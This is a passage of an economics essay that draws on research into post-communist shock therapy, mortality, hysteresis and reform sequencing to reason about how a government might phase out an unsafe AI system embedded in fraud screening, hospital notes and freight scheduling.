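The most serious accusation against shock therapy is that it caused deaths. According to *Geographical divides in male premature mortality in the CEE–FSU European region* (2026), premature deaths among Russian men rose 68 per cent, from 1,113 per 100,000 in 1990 to 1,875 in 1994. The increase in Latvia was almost as large.

Stuckler, King and McKee (2009), in *Mass privatisation and the post-communist mortality crisis*, blamed mass privatisation for some of these deaths. They defined it as moving at least a quarter of large state enterprises into private hands within two years, using vouchers and giveaways to managers and staff. They compared death rates among men aged 15 to 59 in post-communist countries from 1989 to 2002. Mass privatisation was associated with a 12.8 per cent rise in male deaths (95 per cent confidence interval 7.9 to 17.7), after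 they allowed for price and trade reform, changes in income and other differences between countries. If that is right, mass privatisation explains about a fifth of the increase in Russia.

They suggested that unemployment linked mass privatisation to the rise in deaths, because mass privatisation came with a 56 per cent rise in male unemployment. They also found that high membership of social organisations may have been protective. Where more than 45 per cent of people belonged to one, deaths rose by only 3.4 per cent, which could have been due to chance.

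The World Bank's *Mass privatization and mortality* recounts how critics quickly objected that Poland had used shock therapy without a rise in deaths like Russia's. But Poland freed its prices quickly and delayed selling its large state enterprises for years. Its experience is a counterexample to the claim that shock therapy as a whole raises deaths, but Stuckler and colleagues did not make that claim.

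John Earle and Scott Gehlbach found more damaging problems when they tried to reproduce the result. In *Did Mass Privatisation Really Increase Post-Communist Mortality?* (2010), they point out that the link with deaths existed only in the former Soviet Union, so they concentrated on those countries. They made three changes to the analysis:

- They recoded mass privatisation, because the data did not match the published definition.
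- They allowed one or two years for privatisation to affect deaths.
- They allowed for each country's long-term trend in mortality.

Any one of these changes made the link much weaker, and any two removed it. With a two-year delay and country trends, privatisation appeared to reduce deaths. *Mass Privatisation and the Post-Communist Mortality Crisis* (Earle and Gehlbach, 2010) also compared regions within Russia and found no evidence that privatisation had increased deaths there in the early 1990s. It found little support for the unemployment link either. According to the World Bank's *The dubious link between privatization and mortality*, Earle's earlier work had found that privatisation usually left employment unchanged or raised it.

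In *Did Mass Privatisation really increase post-Communist male mortality?*, Gerry, Mickiewicz and Nikoloski (2010) reanalysed the data that Stuckler and colleagues had used to argue that it did. They found errors in the data, made what they considered more realistic assumptions about timing, and concluded that the claim "does not stand up to closer scrutiny".

Stuckler, King and McKee (2010) replied that some critics had misrepresented basic mortality data and that some letters from supporters of privatisation were "gratuitously offensive". The two sides were still exchanging replies in 2012.

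The coding error is a plain mistake, but the other two corrections are open to argument. Some men might drink themselves to death within months of losing their job, while others might take years. The correction for country trends is also debatable, because Soviet mortality did not follow a steady trend. RFE/RL reports Earle as saying that it was already rising in 1985 and 1986, before the reforms. But *Geographical divides* shows an abrupt fall in the mid-1980s, during Gorbachev's campaign against alcohol, and a rise only later in the decade. If the campaign postponed some deaths, they would have come in the early 1990s whatever governments did about privatisation. Even so, the result is weak evidence for such a serious claim, because it vanishes after two reasonable changes.

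Comparing whole countries is a poor way to answer the question, as a column published by CEPR, a network of economists, pointed out at the time, because national figures don't show whether the people who died were those affected by the privatisation of particular firms. *The effect of rapid privatisation on mortality in mono-industrial towns* (Azarova, Irdam and colleagues, 2017) therefore compared 20 Russian towns that each depended on one large employer. In ten of them, the main enterprise had transferred at least 90 per cent of its shares to private owners within two years. In the other ten, it had transferred less than half in any two-year period. The researchers paired fast and slow towns that were similar in size, income, health care, death rate and several other respects around the start of the reforms.

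Official records did not link deaths to individual circumstances, so interviewers asked almost 14,000 residents about their parents, siblings and partners. The main analysis covers 12,086 men. In the fast towns, 10.6 per cent died between 1992 and 1998, compared with 9.3 per cent in the slow towns. After adjusting for age, education, occupation, poverty, marriage, smoking and drinking, Azarova and colleagues estimated that men in the fast towns were 13 per cent more likely to die (confidence interval 1 to 26 per cent). The difference for women was similar but could have been due to chance, because far fewer women died.

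Two checks make the comparison of towns more convincing than the comparison of countries. The fast and slow towns had similar death rates from 1985 to 1991, before anyone privatised their factories. Relatives who had lived elsewhere for much of the 1990s also died at the same rate whichever kind of town their family came from.

The estimate is less certain than its confidence interval suggests, though. Men in one town share an employer, a hospital and a local economy, so 12,086 men in 20 towns provide less information than 12,086 unrelated men would. When Azarova and colleagues adjusted only for age, education and occupation, the estimate was 17 per cent, with an interval of 5 to 31. When they also allowed for differences between towns, that interval widened to between 1 and 36. If the interval around the 13 per cent estimate widened as much, it would include zero. However, 13 per cent may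 be too low, because adjusting for drinking hides part of the effect if privatisation made men drink more.

The people interviewed also had to remember events from more than 20 years earlier, and families who had moved away were missing. Stuckler, King, McKee and Popov were all among the researchers, so the study provides new data but isn't an independent check. Despite these limitations, it is the best evidence that the speed of one reform caused deaths.

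It also suggests how this might have happened without mass unemployment. The main employer in such a town often provided housing, health care, meals and nurseries as well as jobs. New private owners stopped providing these, and the town councils that took them over couldn't afford to run them properly. If this was the cause, much of the harm came from losing services unrelated to what the factory made. Anyone withdrawing an embedded AI system could make the same mistake by replacing its official function and overlooking its other uses.

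### Could the countries that collapsed have gone slowly?

Even if slower reform would have done less harm, Russia may not have been able to choose it. China's dual-track system needed officials who could make factories deliver their quotas. The Soviet state was losing that power before the reforms began, so quotas might not have kept its factories supplied.

Roháč adds that voters in Eastern Europe would not have accepted a dual track. Keeping half the plan would have looked like protection for the old communist elite, and people had already seen several half-measures fail under communism. A government might face a similar problem if the public refused to let an unsafe AI system run for another two years after a scandal.

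Slow reform may also look worse than it was, because a country's economic problems can lead it to reform slowly. Governments with many uncompetitive factories had good reason to delay, and their economies would have suffered more than others at any speed of reform. Sergio Godoy and Stiglitz tried to correct for this in 2004 by using each country's starting conditions to predict how fast it privatised. They found that, among countries that had privatised to the same extent, those that did so faster grew more slowly in the 1990s. Their method has the same weakness as Popov's use of democracy, because bad starting conditions also reduce growth directly.

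A lot of the disagreement comes from treating the speed of reform as one thing. Poland freed prices and trade quickly but was slow to sell large enterprises. Russia privatised quickly, but most of its other reforms were slower than Central Europe's, and some were reversed. Stiglitz could therefore cite Russia as proof that shock therapy fails, while Yegor Gaidar, who had led Russia's first reforms, blamed the suffering on reforms that came too slowly or not at all. They could both be right, because Stiglitz was judging Russia by its privatisation.

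The evidence is less contradictory when price reform and privatisation are considered separately. Poland and Vietnam both freed prices quickly, and Poland had a fairly short recession while Vietnam had none. Rapid privatisation looks worse, both for growth and for men's death rates, though critics have seriously weakened some of the evidence. That difference is at least plausible, because a government can correct a bad price within weeks but can't easily take back a factory it has given away.

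Countries that reformed partially did worse than countries that did not reform at all, especially in the first decade, according to *What Have We Learned, and Not Learned, from a Quarter-Century of Transition*, a review from ASEEES, an American association of scholars of the region. The partial reformers had stopped enforcing the central plan before they had working markets. A staged withdrawal of an AI system could go wrong in the same way if hospitals and hauliers lost half of its functions and the money for replacements then ran out.

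## Does the damage from an abrupt removal last?

Damage from an abrupt removal can last a long time without being permanent. A haulage firm that loses its AI scheduler, spends five years training new dispatchers and then plans its routes as well as ever has recovered slowly. If the firm is still worse off long after the AI has come back, the damage is called hysteresis. A government weighing a shutdown needs to know which to expect, because the total harm from a slow recovery eventually stops growing, while hysteresis adds more harm every year.

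A decade before his work on disorganisation, Olivier Blanchard helped to bring the idea into the study of unemployment. Blanchard and Summers (1986), in *Hysteresis and the European Unemployment Problem*, wanted to know why so many Western Europeans were still out of work years after the shocks of the 1970s. British unemployment had never exceeded 3.3 per cent between 1945 and 1970, but by the mid-1980s it was about 12 per cent. Leaving out a constant, they described unemployment in year *t* as

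*u*ₜ = *a* × *u*ₜ₋₁ + *e*ₜ

where *e* is that year's new shock and *a* is the share of last year's unemployment that carries over. A shock that adds 5 percentage points still adds 5*a*ⁿ points after *n* years. If *a* is 0.5, less than 0.2 points remain after five years. If *a* is exactly 1, all 5 points remain for ever, which is hysteresis in the strict sense.

With about a century of data, Blanchard and Summers estimated *a* at 0.93 for Britain and 0.90 for the United States. At 0.93, half of a shock remains after nine and a half years and nearly a quarter after twenty. The British estimate is too imprecise to rule out 1. Blanchard and Summers used "hysteresis" loosely, for any value close to 1. This turned out to be wise, because European unemployment did eventually fall a long way, as Cerra, Fatás and Saxena (2023) point out in their review, *Hysteresis and Business Cycles*. But even a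 shock that fades can last for the rest of a worker's career, as it did for those who lost a job at 50 and reached retirement age before the recovery.

Unemployment may last because firms scrap machinery in a slump and have no work for people afterwards, or because people without jobs lose their skills or stop looking. Blanchard and Summers preferred a third explanation, in which people who still have jobs bargain for wages that protect their own employment, and nobody bargains for those who were laid off. They doubted that lost machinery mattered much, because many countries returned to full employment after the Second World War despite losing a lot of civilian equipment. They thought lost skills were probably part of the answer, but not all of it.

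### Why a firm might neither adopt AI nor give it up

A temporary change can have a lasting effect even if nobody loses a skill. *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* (Dixit, 1989) studies a firm that pays once to enter a market and again to leave it. The firm enters only when conditions are good, but once it is in, they have to become quite bad before leaving is worth the cost.

The same reasoning applies to a firm that paid 6 to adopt an AI system and now saves 1 a month by using it. To go back to working without AI, it would have to pay 12 to rehire and retrain staff. Suppose the firm looks a year ahead and expects the monthly saving, *s*, to stay the same. It should adopt the AI if

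12*s* > 6, or *s* > 0.5

and give it up if

12*s* < −12, or *s* < −1.

A negative saving means the AI costs more than people would. When the saving is between −1 and 0.5, the firm's best choice depends on whether it already uses the AI or people.

| Monthly saving from AI | A firm without AI | A firm with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | adopts it | keeps it |
| 0.3 | stays without | keeps it |
| −0.9 | stays without | keeps it |
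| −1.5 | stays without | gives it up |

Suppose the AI would normally save the firm 0.3 a month, too little to justify adopting it, but a year-long discount from the supplier raises the saving to 1. The firm adopts the AI and keeps it when the discount ends. It would still keep the AI if the saving turned into a loss of 0.9 a month.

A forced shutdown can have the opposite effect. If a government disables the AI for long enough that the firm pays 12 to rehire its staff, and then allows it again, the firm must pay another 6 to readopt it. If the AI saves 1 a month, the firm will do so, having spent 18 to end up where it started. If the AI saves only 0.3 a month, the firm will stay without it, even though it would have kept the AI had there been no shutdown. The reversal cost, or the cost of undoing a step, is therefore 12 for adopting the AI and 6 for removing it.

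Real firms don't know next year's saving, which gives them a reason to wait. A firm that rehires its dispatchers in March will regret it if the AI becomes much cheaper in April. Dixit found that, with this uncertainty, the gap between the two thresholds is significant even when the costs of entering and leaving are small. *Sunk-Cost Hysteresis* (1989) shows that the gap also tends to widen as those costs grow. In the example, if most of the old dispatchers retire and the cost of going back doubles to 24, the firm will keep the AI until it costs 2 a month more than people would.

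The firm's calculation leaves out harm to anyone else. If the AI leaks customers' records, keeping it may still make sense for the firm long after the country would be better off without it.

### When the cost of leaving grows with use

In Dixit's model the cost of leaving is fixed. Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, makes it depend on how long people have used AI. Each person in his model either works alone, producing work worth their own skill (from 0 to 1), or uses AI, producing work worth *b*. Skill grows with practice and shrinks with AI use, and people tend to copy others who are doing better. In the simplest version, the share of people using AI, *x*, changes in proportion to

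*x*(1 − *x*)(*b* − *m*)

where *m* is the average skill of those who still work without it. AI use therefore spreads when *b* is greater than *m* and shrinks when it is smaller.

In a population of experts *m* is 1, so AI spreads only if it is better than an expert. Once everyone relies on it, anyone who stops using it starts with almost no skill and may give up before becoming good enough for others to copy. With Lambiotte's main settings, independent work spreads again only if *b* falls below 0.32, so an AI that had become half as good as the experts it replaced would still keep all its users. As in the model by Park and colleagues, people keep using the AI because it is better than their remaining skill.

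The threshold for return depends on how fast people relearn, not on how fast they forget. When Lambiotte doubled the speed of relearning, the threshold rose from 0.32 to 0.49. How skill is spread through the population also matters. Suppose half the people use AI, average skill is 0.5, and *b* is 0.6. If everyone has a skill of 0.5, those without AI do worse than its users, and AI use grows. If the users have a skill of 0.1 and the others 0.9, AI use shrinks. So a country where a few hospitals never adopted the note-drafting model may find it easier to go back than one where every hospital uses it half the time.

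Lambiotte did not fit the model to data from any workplace. The people in it copy what works for others without considering how well they would do it themselves, whereas a real employer can foresee the loss of skill and pay for training. The model shows how a temporary advantage could leave people reliant on AI after the advantage is gone, but it can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

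### Output after crises

There is much more evidence about recessions. A recession can leave a lasting loss even after growth returns to normal. Suppose a recession cuts output by 10 per cent and the economy then grows by 3 per cent a year, as it did before. Output passes its old peak in less than four years, but it stays 10 per cent below the path it would have followed without the recession.

Cerra and Saxena (2008), in *Growth Dynamics*, found losses like this in data from 190 countries. On average, output stayed 5 per cent lower after a balance-of-payments crisis, in which a country runs short of foreign currency, 10 per cent lower after a banking crisis, and 15 per cent lower when the two came together. Output partly rebounded after civil wars but not significantly after financial crises. This fits Blanchard and Summers' doubts that lasting damage comes mainly from wrecked buildings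 and machines, since wars destroy more of both than financial crises do. Using data up to 2012, Cerra and Saxena concluded in *The Economic Scars of Crises and Recessions* (2018) that every type of recession leaves a permanent loss.

It is less certain that the crises caused these losses. Banks often fail because an economy is already in trouble, and if growth was going to slow anyway, comparing the economy with its earlier growth path overstates the harm done by the crisis. Cerra and colleagues describe such a dispute about the United States after 2008, where productivity growth had begun to slow before the crash.

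Economists have tried to get round this by studying recessions whose causes should have been temporary. In one study that Cerra and colleagues review, Blanchard, Cerutti and Summers examined 122 recessions in 23 rich countries. About 70 per cent left output below its earlier trend, and recessions caused by weak demand were almost as likely to do so as the rest. Jordà, Singh and Taylor studied countries with fixed exchange rates, which must follow interest rates set abroad. They found that since the Second World War, a rise of one percentage point in interest rates has lowered output by about 2.5 per cent over 12 years. This is better evidence that the rate rise caused the lost output, because foreign central banks don't usually raise rates in response to problems in the countries that follow them.

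In the United States, the lasting damage seems to come mostly from people who stop working. *Estimating Hysteresis Effects* (Furlanetto, Lepetit and colleagues, 2025) found that some falls in demand permanently reduced employment and investment but hardly changed output per worker. Long-term unemployment rose, more people left the labour force, and the least productive workers suffered most.

Governments can apparently limit the damage. Countries that cut interest rates or increased public spending after a crisis tended to lose less output over the following years, according to Cerra and colleagues. However, the countries that could afford to spend more may have had healthier economies to begin with.

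### Did the post-communist countries recover?

Most formerly communist countries regained their old output, but many took more than a decade. *Looking Back, Looking Forward* (Grieveson, Gligorov and colleagues, 2019) reports that Poland's output passed its 1989 level in 1996, the Czech Republic's in 2000, Hungary's in 2001, Romania's in 2004 and Russia's in 2007.

These dates are a poor test of lasting damage because they don't show where each country would have been otherwise. Nobody knows how the planned economies would have grown after 1989, and their starting output included goods that nobody wanted. A rough alternative is to compare each country's income per person with Germany's, adjusted for prices. Between 1991 and 2018, Estonia's rose from 28 to 68 per cent of the German level, while Ukraine's fell by 11 percentage points to less than a quarter of it.

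Output had collapsed in the Baltic states too, so a deep collapse does not have to keep a country poor. Estonia then joined the European Union, while Ukraine reformed slowly and was at war from 2014. Later events like these probably explain much of the gap between the two countries. Estonia might have done better still without the collapse, but a comparison with Germany can't show that.

National averages also hide people who never caught up. According to SUERF (2023), a European association of financial economists, only 44 per cent of people in post-communist countries saw their incomes grow faster than the G7 average over roughly 25 years. SUERF attributes this partly to the early recessions and partly to new technology, globalisation and a rapid shift from factories and farms to services.

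### What happened to the people?

Following individuals makes it easier to separate the effects of the transition from those of later events. *Unemployment in Transition and Its Long-Term Consequences*, from FREE Policy Briefs, summarises a 2018 study by Myck and Oczkowska, which used a survey of Poles aged 50 and over that recorded their work histories. Some two decades later, people who had lost a job between 1989 and 1991 because their workplace closed had household incomes almost 30 per cent lower and were about 10 percentage points less likely to own a home.

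People dismissed individually might have ended up poorer anyway, because an employer may choose those who already drink heavily or work badly. A closure puts good and bad workers out of a job alike, so Myck and Oczkowska treat its effect as causal. They found that people who had been unemployed in those years were 11 percentage points more likely to be depressed later, but those whose workplaces had closed were not, so unemployment itself may not have been the cause.

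Some of the lost income may have come from living in towns with failing economies, where factories were more likely to close, rather than from the closures themselves. But the loss lasted strikingly long given that Poland had one of the shortest recessions in the region, so a country can recover even when the people harmed by the change do not.

The transition also had a lasting effect on children. *Transition from Plan to Market, Height and Well-Being* (Adserà, Dalla Pozza and colleagues, 2019) used a 2016 survey of 29 post-communist countries and five others. People who were born in the year their country freed its prices, or were one year old at the time, grew up about 1 centimetre shorter than older and younger people. Adult height partly reflects food and illness in infancy, so this suggests serious hardship. Separate Russian data show a similar gap, which remained in comparisons between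 children of the same mother, so differences between families are an unlikely explanation.

Falling incomes, worse health care and, in Russia, a shortage of meat explain part of the gap. But governments freed prices just as the old system was going bankrupt, and Adserà and colleagues do not claim to know which caused the harm. If it was the bankruptcy, slower reform might not have helped.

The centimetre of height lost in infancy was never regained, which makes it a clear case of hysteresis. Yet by 2016 the people who lost it were better educated than others, earned as much and were more satisfied with their lives. The deaths of the early 1990s, whatever their cause, were also permanent losses. Among survivors, the damage depended a great deal on age. A 45-year-old whose factory closed had much less time to recover than a child with decades of growth and schooling ahead.

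### Delay and haste

Hysteresis is usually a reason to avoid abrupt removal, but it is also a reason not to keep an unsafe AI system for long, because more staff and skills are lost the longer removal is delayed. Abrupt removal does a different kind of damage. If the government disables the freight scheduler overnight, a small haulier with little cash may go bankrupt in the second month. Its drivers find other jobs and its customers sign with someone else, so the firm will not reopen even if the government restores the scheduler in the sixth month. The less time people have to arrange replacements, the more firms are lost in this way, along with whatever their staff knew about working together.

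Economists have measured lasting losses after many sudden crises, though they disagree about the causes. The evidence that dependence on AI becomes steadily harder to reverse is weaker, because it comes mostly from models and short experiments. That is a reason to be unsure how fast the damage from delay grows, but not to assume that the damage is small.

Some lasting effects of a removal could be good. Many American women took jobs during the Second World War, and in 1950 women old enough to have worked then were still more likely to be in the labor force than earlier trends would have predicted. A shutdown might likewise leave a country with more people who can do the work without AI. In Lambiotte's model, if AI is worth 0.6 and a ban lasts until most people's skill is well above that, few of them return to AI when the ban ends, but they all do if the AI is better than any expert.

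A government can reduce the damage from both delay and haste, since the first depends mainly on when a withdrawal starts and the second on how quickly it proceeds. It can start early and remove the system no faster than replacements become ready. Going slowly also does harm, because doctors in the last hospital to lose the note-drafting model get further out of practice at writing notes until it is removed. But the worst combination is keeping the system for ten years because removing it looks too expensive, and then having to switch it off in one night.

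## In what order should an embedded system be withdrawn?

A government that starts a withdrawal early still has to decide which function to remove first. The country with the unsafe model could begin with fraud screening, hospital notes or freight, and a bad choice could leave it with a half-finished withdrawal that nobody is willing to complete. Economists studying the post-communist reforms developed a theory of how to order such changes. They were not writing about AI, so the applications below are inferences.

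### When is a trial step worthwhile?

*The Design of Reform Packages under Uncertainty* (Dewatripont and Roland, 1995) compares carrying out every reform at once with carrying out some first and deciding about the rest later. The first step gives the government information, and if the news is bad, it can turn back with less to undo. But it waits longer for the full benefits, and in the meantime the country has to live with reforms that don't yet work properly together.

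Lecture notes from the Athens University of Economics and Business, AUEB's *Transition*, set out when steps beat a single leap. In simplified notation, let *B* be the expected benefit of doing everything at once, *L* the loss while the reform is half finished, and *V* the expected saving from being able to turn back after bad news. Let *δ* be the share of a benefit's value that remains if it arrives one stage later. Steps are better when

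*δV* > (1 − *δ*)*B* + *L*

In words, the chance to turn back must be worth more than the cost of delay plus the harm done in between.

Suppose the country is considering removing the note-drafting model from its hospitals. If the replacement works, the change brings a benefit of 10, and if it fails, a loss of 20. The chance that it works is 70 per cent, so removing the model everywhere at once has an expected benefit of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. The government could instead try the replacement in a few hospitals, losing 1 if it has to undo the trial. This would reduce the loss by 19 in the 30 per cent of cases where the replacement fails, so *V* is 0.3 × 19 = 5.7. The table shows, for *δ* = 0.9, how much harm the trial could do and still be worthwhile.

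| Situation | *B* | *V* | A trial is better if *L* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 1 | 5.7 | 5.03 |
| Undoing the trial costs 18 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.44 |
| The replacement is 95% certain to work | 8.5 | 0.95 | 0.005 |
| The trial reveals nothing | 1 | 0 | never |

A trial is most useful when the government doesn't know whether the replacement will work and can undo the trial with little loss. When the government is almost sure, the loss from waiting is about as large as the gain from the trial. A serious danger also weakens the case for a trial. If the model may leak every patient's record next month, removing it one stage later brings much less than nine-tenths of the benefit of removing it now.

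A trial can also give misleading results, because a few hospitals without the model could borrow staff from their neighbours, which would be impossible if every hospital lost it.

Merlevede and Schoors (2005), in *On the speed of economic reform*, used data from 25 post-communist countries to estimate how reversing reforms affected growth. They estimated that undoing half a point of reform on the EBRD index lowered a country's growth that year by about 2 percentage points if the country had previously scored 2, and by about 6 points if it had scored 3. In their simulations, even a fairly small chance of reversal made slow reform better than fast reform. However, they assumed from the start that reversals reduce growth more the further reform has gone, so the data can only be used to estimate the size of that increase if the assumption is right. Their estimate of the immediate cost of new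 reforms is also about ten times the average that Babecký and Havránek found, and is too imprecise to rule out zero.

The assumption is reasonable, and something similar probably applies to AI. A hospital two months into a trial still has its old templates and a contract for the model, but after two years it may have lost both.

### Keeping old commitments while new work moves

In *Reform without Losers*, Lau, Qian and Roland explain how China's dual-track system, which kept quotas at the plan's price and let any further output sell at the market price, could make an economy more efficient without making anyone worse off. Suppose a tractor factory is entitled to 100 tonnes of steel at 50 a tonne, when the market price would be 80. If the government frees the price completely, the factory must pay 3,000 more for the same steel. Under the dual track, it still gets its 100 tonnes at the old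 price, while the steelworks can earn 80 on each extra tonne. This in effect compensates the factory by 3,000. Because that amount is fixed, it doesn't distort anyone's decision about whether to make or buy another tonne.

Lau, Qian and Roland note in *Pareto-Improving Economic Reforms through Dual-Track Liberalization* that this works only if the original plan was feasible and the state keeps enforcing it. Where the government never had full control, people can exploit the difference between the two tracks. Che and Facchini (2007) show in *Dual track reforms* that this can waste resources or leave some people worse off.

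The government could freeze the unsafe model's workload on the day it announces the withdrawal. The model would keep scheduling hauliers' existing routes, but the replacement would handle any new routes, hospital clinics and bank customers. Nobody would lose a service overnight, the replacement would start with a light load, and dependence on the unsafe model would stop growing. The government could then cut the frozen workload in stages.

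This analogy has two weaknesses. The steel quota did not harm those who received it, whereas a model that leaks records will keep leaking them for as long as it is in use, so a freeze limits the harm of keeping the model but does not remove it. A freeze may also be hard to enforce, because a haulier could pass off a new route as an old one, and the government would need usage records from the developer to check.

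### Problems with half-measures

Mixing old and new rules can do harm if the state stops enforcing the deliveries that the old rules required. *The Transition to a Market Economy* (Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny, 1992) studies a reform that let producers sell to private firms at any price but to state firms only at the state's price. Suppose an engine is worth 200 to a state tractor factory and 130 to a private workshop. The factory may pay only 100 and the workshop offers 120, so the producer sells to the workshop. The low price that was supposed to help the factory prevents it from getting the engine, and the country loses 70 of value.

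Engineers who can build replacements might be scarce during an AI withdrawal. If public hospitals have a fixed pay scale and banks do not, starting the withdrawal in both at once could send most of the engineers to the banks, even if the hospitals need them more. The government could prevent this by relaxing the hospitals' pay limits, reserving some engineers for them, or starting the two withdrawals at different times.

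Half-measures can also give some people a reason to keep them in place, as supporters of shock therapy had feared. *Winners Take All* (Hellman, 1998) found that the people who had done well out of early reforms opposed further reform more persistently than those who had lost from it. They had welcomed the first reforms but wanted the process to stop before it reduced their profits. For example, bankers who profited from distorted financial markets opposed measures to bring down inflation, and managers who had become owners of their firms resisted outside supervision. Many economists had instead expected the losers to vote reform down. Voters did throw out reform governments in six of the eleven countries that had reformed most, but the new governments reversed hardly anything.

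If Hellman is right, countries that stopped liberalising halfway should have had the largest losses and the most concentrated gains. He grouped the countries that war had not affected according to how far they had liberalised.

| Extent of reform | Output in 1994 (1989 = 100) | Rise in income inequality (Gini coefficient) |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced | 83 | 18% |
| High intermediate | 65 | 43% |
| Low intermediate | 57 | 53% |
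| Slow | 72 | 30% |

The pattern fits, but Hellman says that the evidence on inequality cannot support causal claims, and deep slumps may have stopped some reforms, rather than stalled reforms causing the slumps. The grouping is also debatable. It puts Estonia among the high intermediate reformers, although most accounts treat it as one of the fastest, so its deep slump makes partial reform look worse.

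Still, an AI withdrawal could create the incentive. Suppose the government takes the scheduler away from small hauliers first and lets the five largest keep it, because so many deliveries depend on those firms. The five can then plan routes more cheaply than their competitors and win their customers. Each year they can argue that the country is not ready for the last stage, and this becomes more accurate as more freight depends on them. Pentagon staff who delayed replacing Claude mostly wanted to keep a tool they liked, whereas these firms would be protecting a growing income.

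Hellman proposes restraining the winners and giving the losers more say. For freight, that could mean charging the exempt firms a fee that cancels their advantage and giving the small hauliers a vote on whether the exemption continues.

### Why people may reject a change that would help them

Fernandez and Rodrik (1991), in *Resistance to Reform*, show how a majority can vote against a reform that would benefit a majority. In a version of their example with 100 voters, 40 people work in an industry that is certain to benefit, and each of them will gain 0.2. Of the other 60, 20 will also gain 0.2 and 40 will lose 0.2, but nobody knows which of them will be the lucky ones. The total net gain is

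60 × 0.2 − 40 × 0.2 = 4

Each of the 60 uncertain voters, however, expects

(20 × 0.2 − 40 × 0.2)/60 = −0.067

They all vote no, and the reform loses 60 to 40, even though 60 people would have gained from it. This can happen even if nobody is irrational or afraid of risk.

The result is likely to be the same at the next vote, because voters can't learn who would have gained from a reform that never happens. They may reverse a reform that passes, because they then learn who gained and who lost. In another of their examples, 10 of 100 voters are sure to gain 0.3. Of the other 90, 20 will gain 0.3 and 70 will lose 0.067, but none of them knows which group they are in, so each expects to gain about 0.015. All 100 vote for the reform, but the 70 who lose can then repeal it. Fernandez and Rodrik conclude that uncertainty favours leaving things as they are.

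Compensation could solve the problem in the first example. The 60 winners gain 12 in total, so they could pay the losers the 8 they lost and still come out ahead. But once the reform is in place, the winners are a majority and can vote to stop paying, so the 60 uncertain voters have good reason to doubt a promise of compensation.

Ciccone's comment, also titled *Resistance to Reform*, disputes the general conclusion. In Fernandez and Rodrik's full model, people can move into the industry that benefits, and some who move will then vote to keep a reform they would have opposed if they had known the cost of moving. Uncertainty can therefore help a reform survive as well as prevent it. Ciccone also points out that if voters know only the overall distribution of gains and losses, and nothing about their own prospects, they will pass exactly those reforms whose total gains exceed their total losses.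 In the first example, each of the 100 voters would then expect to gain 0.04, and all would vote yes. The reform fails in the original version because 40 people already know they will gain, so everyone else has worse odds.

Removing the freight scheduler could produce a similar vote. Former dispatchers would know that hauliers need them back, but warehouse workers and shopkeepers would not know whether late deliveries would cost them their jobs. The government could pay compensation before it switches the scheduler off, so that nobody has to trust a later majority. It could also run a trial in one region to show people elsewhere what to expect, but this may backfire by showing people that they are going to lose. In the version of the theory that AUEB sets out, reforming in steps never does better than reforming all at once if people are uncertain only about who will gain. The advantage of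 steps is that people learn whether the reform works at all.

*Ten Years After . . . Transition and Economics* (Roland 2001) recommends starting with the reforms most likely to please voters. If the reforms depend on each other, voters who like the first one must either accept the next or lose what they have gained. Starting with the most painful reform gives voters a reason to reverse it.

Roland also finds a contradiction in the usual case for doing everything at once. Its supporters say that reforms depend on each other too much for half of them to work alone, but also that a half-finished reform can get stuck. If the halfway state really is unstable, he argues, the country can't stay there and must move forward or back. Hellman's account suggests that a country might get stuck anyway, because a situation that is bad for nearly everyone can last if the few people who profit from it can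 block the next step. Roland's advice therefore works better where voters make the decisions than where the five largest hauliers do.

### A withdrawal order for the three services

These results suggest building and testing a replacement for each of the unsafe model's services before removing anything. The replacements can be crude. Roland argues that temporary institutions suited to a country's circumstances can serve until better ones develop, and a fraud screen with a few simple rules may do the same. The banks need to know how much fraud it would miss.

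They can find out by running both systems in parallel. The model and the replacement would each score every payment, and the model's score would still determine whether it was blocked. Customers' complaints over the following weeks would show which payments were fraudulent, and so which system had caught more of them. Hospital notes are harder to test this way, because a doctor who has seen the model's draft is no longer writing independently. Hospitals would have to turn the model off on some days, as the Polish clinics did with their polyp detector.

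If one team of engineers has to build all three replacements in turn, the government must choose an order. Let *h* be the harm a service does in each month that it stays on the model, and *t* the number of months needed to replace it. Replacing service A before service B keeps B on the model for an extra *t*ᴬ months, which does harm of *h*ᴮ*t*ᴬ. The opposite order does harm of *h*ᴬ*t*ᴮ. So A should go first if

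*h*ᴬ/*t*ᴬ > *h*ᴮ/*t*ᴮ

This gives a precise meaning to starting where the danger is high and replacement is easy. The following figures are invented, but they reflect the great harm that leaked medical records do and the time hospitals would need to reduce the number of patients per doctor.

| Service | Harm per month (*h*) | Months to replace (*t*) | *h*/*t* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud screening | 4 | 2 | 2 |
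| Hospital notes | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Freight | 1 | 4 | 0.25 |

The best order is fraud screening, then hospital notes, then freight, which results in 68 units of harm before the model is gone. Starting with hospital notes, the most dangerous service, followed by fraud screening and freight, would raise this to 80. Starting with the services that are quickest to replace would raise it to 86, because hospital notes would come last. Some precautions need no replacement and should start immediately. For example, hauliers could remove customers' names from bookings on the first day.

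The calculation treats the three services as separate units, but each consists of several linked functions. A hospital's billing software may require notes in the model's format, so replacing the notes alone could stop the bills. If a haulier changes its scheduler but the depot it delivers to does not, lorries may arrive when nobody is there to unload them. Linked functions should therefore be replaced at the same time.

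A government can take linked functions off the model together without doing so across the whole country at once. *Coordinating Reforms in Transition Economies* (Qian, Roland and Xu, 1999) relates the choice between sudden reform and local experiments to how an economy was organised. It models Eastern Europe and the Soviet Union as organisations divided by specialised task, and China as one divided into more self-contained units. A self-contained unit is easier to experiment on because it contains most of the functions that depend on each other. By the same reasoning, the government could remove the model from notes, billing and appointments at one hospital before doing so at others. Banks could change their fraud screening one at a time, while freight might have to change by region, with hauliers and depots switching on the same day.

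The government should also fix a date for permanently shutting down the model, and prevent those who profit from the model from delaying the shutdown. It could, for example, pass a law under which permission to run the model expires unless parliament votes to renew it. Neither the developer nor the hauliers still using the model should sit on the body that advises parliament.

A firm date also gives people a reason to prepare. In Fernandez and Rodrik's model, people may not adapt to a reform they expect to be temporary. A haulier that thinks the scheduler will be back next year has little reason to rehire dispatchers. Dewatripont and Roland find that gradual reform may encourage firms to invest because they gain less by waiting, but presumably only if they believe the later steps will follow.

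### Where these rules conflict

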